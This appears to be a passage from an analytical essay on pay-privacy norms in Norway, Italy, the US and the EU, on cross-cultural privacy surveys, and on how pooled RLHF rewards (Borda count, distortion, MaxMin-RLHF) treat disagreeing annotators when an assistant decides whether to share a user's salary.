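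The arrangement is still in place. *Search the tax lists*, the Norwegian Tax Administration's guide to the service, says that users must log in, be at least 16, and view no more than 500 people a month. Anyone whose details are viewed can see the viewer's name, year of birth and postal area. Nobody can opt out, although the lists leave out some groups, including minors and people with a secret address. The lists for 2025 came out on 2 December 2026. In the preceding year, people made about 1.3 million searches, and slightly more than 280,000 people checked who had viewed them. The press still gets the data for journalism, under an agreement on how it may be used, and Vest-Telemark Blad published lists of the top earners in six nearby municipalities alongside its report.

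Even so, a Norwegian can't look up a colleague's salary. The lists give net income after deductions, net wealth and tax. Nina Schanke Funnemark, the head of the tax administration, says people commonly misunderstand them as showing what someone is paid or the real value of what they own. A user with a salary of 62,000 and a large mortgage would be listed with a much lower income. Her assistant would still have to decide what to tell the colleague, and it couldn't justify stating her exact salary by claiming it was already public.

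### Italy's few hours of openness

Italy tried something similar in 2008 and reversed it almost at once. On 30 April the revenue agency posted data from every Italian taxpayer's 2005 tax return on its website. l'Unità, in *Redditi on line, scoppia una bufera politica* (2008), reported that people rushed to look up the incomes of friends, competitors, neighbours and television personalities, and that the site crashed before the data protection authority blocked the lists. Vincenzo Visco, the deputy minister responsible for tax, defended the publication as an act of democracy.

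Italian law already made the income lists public, so it is too simple to say that Norwegians consider income public and Italians consider it private. Each year the revenue agency, the Agenzia delle Entrate, deposited the lists with municipalities and local tax offices, where anyone could read them for a year. In a statement on 5 May 2008, the agency argued that only the medium was new. It said even the medium was only relatively new, because newspaper articles giving people's incomes stay freely available online for a long time.

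The data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, rejected this argument the next day. Its decision, *Taxpayers' Lists on the Internet* (2008), depends largely on the differences between reading a list in an office and downloading it:

- The local lists covered only people who lived in the area, whereas the website made every taxpayer's data available throughout Italy and abroad.
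- Visitors to an office could read the lists but not copy them. Website users saved copies within hours, and could go on to build databases, alter the figures or sell them.
- Access at the offices ended after a year, but nobody could enforce a time limit on copies that people had already downloaded.

The Garante also objected that the agency had no legal basis for posting the lists, had not consulted the Garante, and had not properly informed taxpayers. It banned further publication online and warned that people who passed on the downloaded data could face criminal penalties. It did not object to the lists being public. The Agenzia delle Entrate accepted the decision and pointed out that anyone could still see the lists at the local offices.

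Italy and Norway therefore ended up with more similar rules than their reputations suggest. Both kept tax records open but made them harder to browse idly. In Italy people had to go to an office in person, and in Norway they now have to leave their names. Perez-Truglia similarly says that transparency is not a lever that is "either on or off". A reward model that learned "tax data is private in Italy" from the events of 2008 would have learned something false. Italy's data protection authority enforced a rule about the terms of access, which a developer could state in a prompt.

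We can't learn much from either case about what individual Italians or Norwegians wanted. The rush to the Italian website shows that many people were curious about others, but they may still have objected to the exposure of their own data. The Garante based its decision on its reading of a statute, which doesn't measure public opinion.

### Permission to talk, and silence

In the United States, federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who discuss their pay, and between 2016 and 2018 thirteen states passed laws to punish employers who retaliate against them. About half of US organisations prohibit such discussions anyway, according to Smit and Montag-Smit's post for the LSE.

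Cullen and Perez-Truglia doubt that employers' rules alone explain why workers don't discuss pay. They cite a national survey by Sun and colleagues from 2017 and 2018, in which about half of workers said their employer banned or discouraged talk about pay. Of those who were free to talk, between 37% and 48% still did not, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. In another survey, 70% of Americans aged 18 to 36 said they never discussed their salaries with coworkers. Employers' rules evidently have some effect, but many workers stay silent without them. The salaries of US state employees are available online under their full names, yet a teacher at a state university may well find it rude when a colleague asks about their salary instead of looking it up.

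People also distinguish between being allowed to discuss their pay and having their employer disclose it. Smit and Montag-Smit surveyed more than 400 employed adults, and 60% wanted employers to let workers discuss pay with one another. Only 41% wanted organisations to disclose pay themselves, and 35% wanted it kept confidential. Smit and Montag-Smit attribute the difference to control, since employees who are free to discuss their pay can choose whom they tell.

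The form of disclosure matters at least as much. In a separate survey of 2,033 employees at the same Southeast Asian bank, Cullen and Perez-Truglia asked about two imaginary websites. One would give the average salary for each position and unit, and 65% said it would make them better off. The other would list every employee's name and salary, and only 13% said the same. A question about "pay transparency" that didn't specify which kind would have obscured this difference.

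A salary range is less exact than a figure, but it still describes one identifiable person. A reply modelled on the popular website would give an average instead, such as "people in this role here earn about 60,000 on average". That would help a colleague who wants to know whether she is underpaid, and it would reveal little about the user. The assistant could give this reply only if it had the data and the right to share it.

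### Comparing countries with questionnaires

To compare countries, researchers need to ask people in each one the same questions about money. One tool for this is the questionnaire that Jourard and Lasakow introduced in *Some Factors in Self-Disclosure* (1958). It has ten items on each of six topics: opinions, tastes, work, money, personality and the body. Respondents mark how fully they have disclosed each item to particular people, such as their mother, their father and their closest friends. Each item scores up to two points, so a person's money score for any one listener ranges from 0 to 20. The students who took the original version had disclosed less about money, personality and the body than about opinions, tastes and work.

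In *Differences in Self-Disclosure Patterns Among Americans Versus Chinese* (1995), Guo-Ming Chen compared how much American and Chinese students disclosed about several topics, including money. The Americans reported disclosing more about every topic.

This design has a real advantage over many privacy surveys, because it names the recipient. But the result is weaker evidence about money than it appears. If Americans disclosed more on every topic, the difference may have little to do with finances in particular. They might simply talk about themselves more, or be readier to say on a form that they do. A better test of a money norm would ask whether the gap between money and, say, hobbies is larger in one country than in the other. If American students averaged 10 on money and 15 on hobbies, and Chinese students 6 and 11, the national difference would be large and the difference in how they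 treat money would be nil. (These scores are invented.)

Students are also a poor sample for this subject. Most have never negotiated a salary or had colleagues who might resent their pay, and what they tell their parents about money may depend on who is paying the tuition. The students in Chen's study are now around fifty, and today's students in either country may answer differently. Finally, the questionnaire records what people have disclosed, so a low score could come from someone who refuses to talk about money or from someone nobody has asked. An assistant should treat the two differently.

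The other evidence on whether the salary taboo varies between countries is patchy. Cullen and Perez-Truglia cite reports of the taboo from the United States, Canada and Israel, as well as their own results from Southeast Asia. In surveys from seven developed countries, more than 62% of employees would share their pay if they could do so anonymously. This looks more like a widespread taboo with local variations than a trait of particular cultures. But these studies used different questions and different kinds of participants, so they can't be used to rank countries, and none tested how well a person's country predicts their decisions.

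### A law meant to change the norm

The European Union is trying to use law to reduce secrecy about pay. Its Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, is mainly meant to achieve equal pay for women and men. According to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026), employers may no longer ask applicants what they earned in previous jobs, and must be much clearer from the outset about pay and the criteria for setting it. Employees can also ask how their employer sets their pay and what colleagues doing the same or equivalent work earn on average.

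Member states had until June 2026 to write these rules into national law, and most missed the deadline. As of 18 September, according to Euractiv, only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had done so fully. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had done so in part, and thirteen countries were working on drafts or had sent them to parliament. Austria, Croatia, Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Luxembourg had not published any text. Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026), a bulletin from an employment law firm, reports that a decree intended to implement the rules came into force in Spain on 19 November.

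The European Commission had not begun formal proceedings when Euractiv reported on the delay. A week later, the Commission sent most member states warning letters about other overdue directives, on subjects from hydrogen markets to toy safety. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) does not mention the pay rules in its account of those letters.

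Employers' habits are changing slowly too. In a survey for the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, more than half of Irish employers said they didn't state salaries in job advertisements, and only a fifth thought they had made significant progress on the outstanding issues (*Employers increasingly wary of changes to come under pay transparency rules*, The Irish Times, 2026).

The directive requires employers to disclose pay, but it does not oblige employees to tell colleagues what they earn. Employers mostly disclose averages instead of lists of names, as the bank's employees preferred. An average can still expose someone in a small team. If two people do the same job and their average salary is 60,000, the one who earns 58,000 can work out that the other earns 62,000. In such cases, the directive lets member states restrict the figures to workers' representatives and public bodies.

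It is harder to say whether the law will also change manners. Cullen and Perez-Truglia accept that norms may adapt in the long run to the rules that firms and governments set, but they doubt that this will happen in the short run. Their experiment supports that doubt, because most employees kept their salaries private even while the bank was encouraging them to take part. Even so, a reward model trained on European judgments from 2024 could go out of date sooner in some countries than in others. For example, it might still treat a question about a team's average pay as prying when the person asking has a legal right to the answer from the employer.

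### What changes from one place to another

In these cases the same broad subject, what someone earns, comes with quite different arrangements for who can find out.

| Setting | Who can find out | What they learn | On what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | Coworkers the employee chooses to tell | Salary | The employee decides, and the bank disapproves |
| Norway's tax lists | Anyone who is 16 or over and can log in | Net income, net wealth and tax | The person can see who looked |
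| Italy's local lists in 2008 | Anyone who visits the office | Tax data on local residents | Available for a year, with no copying |
| The EU directive | Workers, from their employer | Average pay for the same or equivalent work | On request |

Most of the variation in the table is in who may receive the information, exactly what type of information it is, and the terms of disclosure. A developer can write all of these into the prompt, so even a pooled reward model could score the replies differently in Oslo and Dublin without having learned how Norwegians and Irish people differ. The country is useful mainly for identifying which rules apply, and an up-to-date summary of those rules would probably work better than a country label.

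Countries may also differ in their overall level of secrecy, but there is much less evidence for this than national reputations suggest. Within that one bank, preferences ranged from paying to reveal a salary to turning down four days' pay to keep it private. Even an accurate national average would explain almost none of that variation.

What it means to ask about someone's income is the hardest of these things to put into a prompt. At the bank, a coworker who asks about pay is breaking a norm that most people accept, and is probably offering to reveal her own. She may be a close friend, or desperate to know whether she is underpaid. In a workplace where everyone talks about money, the same question could be small talk. In Norway, looking up someone's tax records also sends them a message, because they can see the search.

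An AI assistant can unintentionally remove that last feature. If it answers the colleague without telling the user, the colleague has made an anonymous search. Norwegians largely stopped making such searches once the people they looked up could find out who had searched. In any country, an assistant that always told its user who had asked, and warned askers that it would, might deter people who were only curious. It would still have to decide what to tell those who asked anyway.

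## How much a person's country reveals: a study of eight countries

In *Cross-Cultural Privacy Prediction* (2017), Li, Kobsa and colleagues tested how well a person's country predicts their privacy decisions, using a survey of 9,625 people in Australia, Canada, China, Germany, India, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that culture improves predictions and recommend that privacy tools take it into account. But their figures show a very small improvement, even though some average differences between countries are large.

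### The survey

The market research firm Ipsos recruited about 1,200 adults in each country. Participants answered questions about themselves and their attitudes to privacy. They then read short scenarios in which an organisation collects their data, and marked each one acceptable or not. In one scenario, a person uses a phone to give their location and contact list to a company with no offices in their country. The company will use the information as agreed, and the person will save time or money.

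The 192 scenarios varied how the data was collected (including the type of data and the device), the organisation, the purpose, and what the person gets in return. Li and colleagues write that each participant saw six of them. *Contextual Determinants for Users' Acceptance of Personal Data Processing* (Leon, Kobsa and Nguyen, 2016), a companion report on the same survey, describes six screens with four scenarios each, or 24 per person and 231,000 answers in total. The figure of 24 is almost certainly right, because six answers per person doesn't fit one of the accuracies Li and colleagues report. An accuracy of 74.5463% would then mean 43,050.5 correct predictions, which is not a whole number.

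The answers are more than a decade old. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why context is key in re-establishing trust* (2014), the project began in 2013 and its findings were out by May 2014. All the scenarios also involve organisations collecting data, so the answers are only indirect evidence about what people would tell a colleague.

### What culture added

Li and colleagues made their predictions with decision trees. The algorithm finds the input that best separates acceptable from unacceptable scenarios, divides the answers by that input, and repeats this within each group. To check that a tree could predict answers it wasn't built from, the researchers split the answers at random into ten parts, built the tree on nine and tested it on the tenth, and did this ten times.

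| Inputs | Accuracy | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 74.55% | 0.637 |
| Demographics, situation and attitudes | 76.16% | 0.722 |
| The same, plus country | 76.35% | 0.730 |
| The same, plus Hofstede's cultural scores instead of country | 76.80% | 0.741 |

A model that uses only details such as age, gender, job and income has an accuracy of 74.55%. A model that ignored these details and always gave the more common answer would have exactly the same accuracy. This is clear from the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of a model's predictions of an answer that are right) with recall (the share of the actual cases of that answer that the model correctly predicts).

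Suppose the commoner answer makes up 74.55% of the total and the model always predicts it. Its precision for that answer is 0.7455 and its recall is 1, so F = 2 × 0.7455 × 1 / (0.7455 + 1) = 0.854. For the rarer answer, which the model never predicts, F is 0. Weighting the two by how common the answers are gives 0.7455 × 0.854 + 0.2545 × 0 = 0.637, the figure in the table. (Li and colleagues don't report which answer was commoner.)

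Demographics alone did not improve accuracy over always guessing the same answer. Information about the situation and the person's attitudes raised accuracy by 1.61 percentage points, and culture raised it by another 0.64, for a total gain of 2.25 points. Out of 1,000 answers, always guessing the same answer gets about 745 right and the full model gets about 768. Culture accounts for about six of the additional correct answers.

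Country does better on another of the paper's measures, information gain, which is how much an input by itself reduces uncertainty about the answer. Country scores 0.042 bits, almost as much as the way of collecting the data (0.043) and more than any attitude. But one answer makes up 74.55% of the total, which leaves about 0.82 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the country removes only about 5% of that.

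Individuals may still be predictable. The inputs did not include what each person had accepted in other scenarios, which might well have been more useful than anything in the table.

### Hofstede's scores and the country label

Li and colleagues also conclude that Hofstede's cultural dimensions predict privacy decisions better than country does. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher, scored countries on these dimensions, originally using surveys of IBM employees. In a country with high individualism, for example, people look after mainly themselves and their immediate families. High power distance means that people accept unequal power.

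The researchers gave each participant the scores of the country they lived in, so every American had an individualism score of 91, however individualistic they were themselves. Since the eight countries have eight different individualism scores, giving a model this score is equivalent to giving it the country's name. Neither this score nor those for the other five dimensions can add anything about the individual. The tree with all six scores was as accurate, to four decimal places, as the tree with individualism alone.

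The scores probably worked better than the country label because of how the algorithm handles numbers. When trees of this type split on the label, they normally give each country its own branch, which breaks the data into eight smaller pieces. With a score, the algorithm can make a single cut, such as one at an individualism score of 50, which separates China and India from the other six countries. The results for the separate dimensions fit this explanation.

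| Score added | China | India | Other six countries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 20 | 48 | 67–91 | 76.80% |
| Indulgence | 24 | 26 | 40–78 | 76.80% |
| Power distance | 80 | 77 | 31–40 | 76.74% |
| Pragmatism | 87 | 51 | 21–83 | 76.61% |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 30 | 40 | 29–65 | 76.59% |
| Masculinity | 66 | 56 | 5–66 | 76.16% |

The top three dimensions all separate China and India from the other six countries. China scores the same as Germany and the United Kingdom on masculinity, which added almost nothing.

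When Li and colleagues used logistic regression instead of trees, the advantage of Hofstede's scores over the country label shrank to 0.0034 percentage points, or about eight answers out of 231,000. With naive Bayes, which treats every input as separate evidence, adding the country lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and adding the six scores lowered it by 3.1. The researchers suspect overfitting, but counting nearly the same label six times would also lower accuracy.

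Cultural scores could still help a developer estimate how people would react in a country nobody has surveyed, based on reactions in countries with similar scores. Li and colleagues got the same results when they reran their models with each country left out in turn, but they didn't use the other seven to predict reactions in the missing country, which would be needed to test this use.

It would also depend on having the right scores. Komisarof and Akaliyski's *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* lists old and unrepresentative data among the problems scholars see in the original individualism scores. The Culture Factor, a consultancy that publishes scores based on Hofstede's work, replaced its individualism scores in October 2023, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The United States' score fell from 91 to 60. The consultancy also warns that not everyone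 reflects their country's culture, and Hofstede insisted that individualism describes societies, not individual people.

### When the purpose changes

Li and colleagues then used regression to test whether the same change in a scenario affects acceptance more in some countries than in others. They report the effects as changes in the odds of acceptance, which are the number of people who accept divided by the number who refuse. If an organisation will use the data to make decisions for the person autonomously, instead of "as I agreed", the odds are 88.9% lower in the United States and 50.6% lower in China.

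Suppose 60% of people in both countries accept a scenario when the use is as agreed (odds of 1.5). With autonomous decisions, the odds fall to 0.17 in the United States and 0.74 in China, so 14% of Americans and 43% of Chinese people would accept it.

Other factors also have different effects in different countries. A benefit to the community raises the odds by 24% in the United States and 128% in China, compared with no benefit. Believing that third parties should be accountable for how they handle personal data goes with greater acceptance in the United States and less in China. So culture affects how people weigh a situation as well as how much they disclose overall, and a reward model that only added a fixed bonus or penalty for each country would miss the differences in how people weigh a situation.

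The exact percentages are less reliable. The regression assumes that each effect changes steadily with a country's individualism score, and the researchers read the American and Chinese figures off the resulting line. They had only eight countries to fit that line, however many people answered. Leon and colleagues fitted each country separately, using only the scenarios about service providers. Their coefficients imply that autonomous decisions lower the odds by about 86% in the United States and 45% in China, fairly close to the figures from the line. But the odds also fall by about 45% in India, where the line predicts 72%. They fall most in Sweden, by 93%, although four of the other countries have higher individualism scores.

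Newer individualism scores may suit Sweden better. *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* (Harris, 2025), a University of Sussex news report, describes an index of 102 countries on which Sweden is the most individualist and the United States is 7.5 points below Britain. The researchers estimate that Hofstede overstated individualism in English-speaking Western countries by 27 points.

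### Large differences and weak predictions

Country hardly improves predictions, even though 14% of Americans and 43% of Chinese people accept the same thing, because most people in both countries refuse. The best guess for everyone is therefore refusal. With equal numbers of Americans and Chinese people, that guess is right about 72% of the time, whether or not the model is given the person's country. Even in this example, country accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the answers, because people within each country disagree so much.

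Like Westin's types, a country label improves accuracy only when it changes the majority answer. If 75% of people had accepted the use they agreed to, then 25% of Americans and 60% of Chinese people would accept autonomous decisions, and knowing the country would raise accuracy from 58% to 67%. Such cases must be uncommon in the survey, or culture would have added more than 0.64 points. Six of the eight countries are also fairly similar on many questions, so knowing the country often helps little.

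This helps reconcile the small gain with Leon and colleagues' conclusion that one global model is too inexact and that each country needs its own. They compared how well models fitted the probabilities of the answers. A model that correctly lowers an estimate from 28% to 14% fits better but still predicts refusal.

An assistant may still need those probabilities, because its threshold for sharing depends on how harmful it is to share wrongly or withhold wrongly. If wrongly withholding is twice as harmful as wrongly sharing, the threshold is one third. The assistant would then share for a Chinese user (43%) and withhold for an American one (14%), although most people in both countries would refuse. Its decision would depend on the user's country, and would still be wrong for 57% of the Chinese users and 14% of the Americans.

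### Rankings that conflict

Other surveys also find differences between countries, but not always in the same direction. *Cultural differences in students’ privacy concerns in learning analytics* (Viberg, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 762 university students in five countries about how they felt about their universities' use of their data. Average concern on a five-point scale was 3.1 in the United States, 2.9 in Spain, 2.8 in South Korea, 2.3 in Germany and 2.0 in Sweden. The American and South Korean students did not differ significantly, even though Hofstede's original individualism scores for their countries are 91 and 18.

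Germans were less worried than Americans in that study, but *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025), on augmented-reality devices that track eye movements, found that Germans were more worried about some kinds of data. Country had no significant effect for other kinds, such as data on a person's activity and stress. German students may have been relaxed about learning data because they trust universities. If so, the recipient matters at least as much as nationality.

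*AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), which compared attitudes to traffic surveillance in China, Europe and the United States, found a similar pattern. Region explained 12% of the variation in acceptance that other factors did not explain, while the type of surveillance explained 29%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since each participant rated every type but belonged to one region. People in all three places liked AI surveillance less if it came with public shaming, but the difference was largest in Europe and smallest in China. As in the study by Li and colleagues, culture changed how much a feature of the situation mattered.

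Viberg and colleagues also measured each student's cultural values, whereas Hofstede's scores describe only whole countries. A student's individualism did not predict any of the five privacy measures, though other values, such as accepting unequal power, predicted some of them. The study's averages and standard deviations imply that about 13% of the variation in individualism and 19% of the variation in privacy concern lay between countries, and the rest lay within them. The 19% may be too high because the researchers recruited differently in each country. The Americans took part for course credit, while the Germans came from an online research platform.

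Li and colleagues suggest that a system could work out a user's country from their IP address, look up that country's cultural scores and tailor its privacy advice to them. It isn't clear what advice a user in Stockholm should get. The Swedes in the survey objected more strongly than anyone else to companies making decisions for them, while the Swedish students were the least worried about what their university did with their data.

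## What happens when one reward is fitted to people who disagree

Country and Westin type explain so little of people's disagreement about privacy that a developer might ignore both and fit one reward to everyone's choices. That reward combines conflicting choices into a single ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it ranks responses by their Borda count. Unlike under majority rule, a response that most people prefer to every alternative can still lose. The Borda count also doesn't account for how much each person has at stake.

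### The voting rule inside the fit

The Borda count of a response is the share of annotators who prefer it to another candidate, averaged over all the other candidates. According to the theorem, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by Borda count.

The proof looks at what happens to one response's score during fitting. If the response wins more comparisons in the data than the current scores predict, raising its score improves the fit. If it wins fewer, lowering its score does. The fit is as good as it can get only when the two match for every response a:

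Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

Both sums run over the candidate responses b, and p(a, b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b. Each response counts as tied with itself, which adds one half to both sides. The right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of candidates. The left-hand side depends on a only through a's score and increases with it, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

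The equation is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who was working out how to rank players in a tournament. Siththaranjan and colleagues added the link to hidden context, such as who each annotator is. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a developer who fits such a reward has chosen a voting rule, even if she meant to stay neutral.

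The theorem assumes unlimited data, candidate pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each response any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. The last assumption matters most because a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so it can't adjust one without affecting others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues in which a reward built on fixed features gives the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers, which a true Borda count would never do.

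### Seventy against thirty

Suppose a colleague asks for the user's salary, and the assistant can only state it or decline. 70% of people want the salary shared and 30% want it withheld. With only two replies, the Borda count ranks the majority's choice first, so stating the salary scores higher than declining, by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

As in the earlier example of 100 annotators, the score gap still records how people split, and it is the optimisation that removes the minority's answer. From an even start, the assistant shares the figure 70% of the time if training pushes with β at 1, and 99.98% of the time with β at 10. (Many papers put β in the denominator and would call this 0.1.)

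Weaker optimisation doesn't help the minority much, though. An assistant that shares the salary 70% of the time also does so for people who want it withheld. Only 58% of replies would then match what the user wanted (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if the assistant always shared. Random withholding also gives little protection, because a single disclosure reveals the salary. If each reply is an independent draw, a colleague who asks five times has a 99.8% chance of learning it.

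Developers can also discard the minority's judgments before they fit a reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several judgments on a comparison and keep only the majority's. In this example, every label would then favour the figure, and the data would not show that 30% of people disagreed.

### A third reply changes the winner

Suppose the assistant can also reply with a salary range. 60% of people rank the figure first, then the range, then declining, and the other 40% rank the range first, then declining, then the figure. For each reply, the table gives the share of people who prefer it to each of the others, the total of those shares, and its score from a Bradley–Terry fit, with the figure's score set to zero.

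| Reply | Preferred to the figure | Preferred to the range | Preferred to declining | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Range | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| Declining | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

The range scores highest because everyone prefers it to declining, even though 60% of people prefer the figure to both alternatives. The fit has to place all three replies on one scale, and it can't match all three percentages at once. Its scores predict that 58% of people prefer the range to the figure, when only 40% do. With β at 10, an assistant that started out equally likely to give each reply would offer the range about 95% of the time.

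Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same pattern of preferences in an example where five people choose among colours. Red wins even though three of them like blue best. They object that the result depends on green, which nobody likes best, because blue would beat red if green weren't an option. Declining has the same effect in the salary example as green does here. If the developer left declining out of the comparisons, the figure would win by 60% to 40%.

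The result also depends on how many wordings of each reply are included. Suppose the language model produces four versions of the reply with the figure, and annotators are indifferent between them. Each version then has a total of 2.7 and the reply with the range has 2.6, so the figure wins even though no annotator's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues consider such near-duplicates a natural problem for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

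Annotators could also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer declining over the range, the range's total would fall to 0.8 and they would get their first choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count gives people this incentive.

So whether the majority's preference wins depends partly on how the developer collects and processes the data. If she kept only the majority's label for each pair, the figure would win both of its comparisons and rank first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison, and one by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the loss can also ensure this.

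It isn't obvious that the majority should get its way here. The salary range is nobody's last choice, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count tends to favour such compromises over replies that some people love and others hate. Critics of the Borda count complain that this rewards blandness, but a bland answer about a salary may be what an office needs. A bigger difficulty is that many privacy questions have no middle option, such as when a colleague asks an assistant whether the user is pregnant.

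### Equal votes, unequal stakes

In the earlier example, 70% of people want the figure shared and 30% want it withheld. If over-disclosure does a person 10 units of harm and over-withholding does 1, the average harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3 when the assistant always shares and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 when it always withholds. Withholding does far less harm, but the pooled reward scores sharing higher.

More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. A second population could also split 70 to 30, but with both errors causing a harm of 1. Sharing now causes an average harm of 0.3 and withholding still causes 0.7, so sharing is better. Both populations make the same choices, so no method that uses only those choices can tell them apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always rank responses by their average value to people.

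The paper's example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which support low-income students in the United States. Training the chatbot on a reward fitted to its users' choices makes it mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who can't afford college without the money.

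The Borda count has this weakness because it uses only a reply's position in a person's ranking and ignores how strongly she feels about it. In a dataset of comparisons, the employees at the Southeast Asian bank who hardly cared whether their salaries stayed secret would count as much as those who turned down $125 to keep them secret.

Weighting preferences by their intensity also has dangers, and Siththaranjan and colleagues caution against catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences. If people could just report how much a disclosure would hurt them, a few who reported enormous harm could make the assistant useless to everyone else. The auction at the bank was harder to manipulate because a false bid could cost the employee money. A developer without such data must decide how much worse one error is than the other, and should say that this was her own judgment.

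### How much a single reward can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much the missing information can reduce people's average utility. It assigns each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any one policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method may give people only half the average utility they could have had.

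In their model, a person picks response a over response b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))), where u is her own utility. (They write β for η, but it has nothing to do with how hard training pushes.) The larger η is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This is 1.08 when η is 1, about 2.5 when η is 5, and 5 when η is 10. More reliable annotators make the problem worse because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. Someone who barely cares will choose almost at random when η is small, which shows up in the totals, but when η is large even a slight preference produces a nearly certain choice.

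The proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake, which is common in privacy. Suppose there are many possible replies to the colleague, and 11% of people get a utility of 1 if the assistant declines and 0 from any other reply. The other 89% get 0 if it declines and 0.05 from any other reply. With η at 5, the 11% choose declining over another reply almost every time, while the 89% choose the other reply only 56% of the time because they hardly care. These effects cancel, so every reply, including declining, wins half of its comparisons, and the data look as if people chose at random. Yet the average utility of declining is about 0.11, compared with 0.04 for any other reply.

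RLHF's distortion can exceed this minimum. Without the penalty that keeps an assistant close to its starting point, it is at least about twice the minimum for large η, and with the penalty it can grow exponentially in η. Nash learning, an alternative that trains the assistant so that no other policy would beat it in a head-to-head vote, reaches the minimum. These are worst-case results, and distortion may be much lower for a real population. Collecting a little more data from each person would also help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the different types of people in a population, given some assumptions about its structure, and that the time someone takes to choose is also evidence of how strongly they feel.

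Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the analysis to assistants that are given each user's group labels. In their simplest example, half of people value only the first of two responses and the other half value only the second. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, while one that gives each type the response it values achieves 1. They also tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best fixed policy would have been 28% better than Nash learning, which ignored the groups, but only 8% better than their method. The worst case doesn't improve at all if the group labels carry no information about preferences, and Westin's types carry almost none.

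A better-known result looks at groups instead of averages. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. They compare the policy trained on the pooled reward with the one that would be best for a particular group, and prove that the gap between them, measured by the group's own reward, can't fall below a certain level. In simplified form, that level is proportional to

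β² × ε × (1 − s)

where β again sets how hard training pushes, ε measures how far the group's preferences differ from other people's, and s is the group's share of the population. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this. The theorem shows that a distinctive group must lose something, but the loss may be small. The group's size also has less influence than one might expect, since the bound for a group of 1% is only about twice the bound for a group of 50%.

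Their experiments show a larger effect. They had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different tastes, trained one reward model on a mixture of the groups' choices, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
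| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

At 10:1, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance. Most of the drop in accuracy has already happened at 2:1, so the model can serve a group poorly even when that group supplies a third of the data. The last column, which is calculated from the others, shows that overall accuracy can hide this problem. A developer who tested on a representative sample would see 69% at both 1:1 and 10:1, and would have no reason to suspect that the model was failing one of the groups. However, simulated users are probably more consistent than real ones, so the pattern may be less stark with people.

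Pooling is bad for more than some fixed minority. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone can be in the minority on several matters at once. If 70% of people agreed on each of ten unrelated privacy questions, only about 3% would side with the majority on all ten. Almost everyone would find the pooled assistant wrong on at least one question, and on average people would find it wrong on three.

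The same work cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. It correctly notes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to rewards and uses it only as motivation. The case against pooling doesn't depend on the theorem, because Ana and Bo want opposite replies to the same question and one answer can't suit both.

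### When disagreement is error

All these results treat a choice as evidence of a preference, which isn't always safe. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes pooling as a form of measurement that works under three conditions: annotators understand the question in the same way, they already have stable views, and the interface records those views without distorting them. When all three hold, disagreement is mostly random error, and averaging removes it.

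Privacy judgments often don't meet the condition that views be stable. An annotator who has never had an AI assistant may have no opinion about what it should tell a colleague until someone asks her, and may answer differently next week. According to the paper, such answers still contain some information about what she cares about, but they don't carry over reliably to new situations. This undermines personalisation as well as pooling, because an assistant may treat Bo's refusal as his settled wish when it was only a passing mood.

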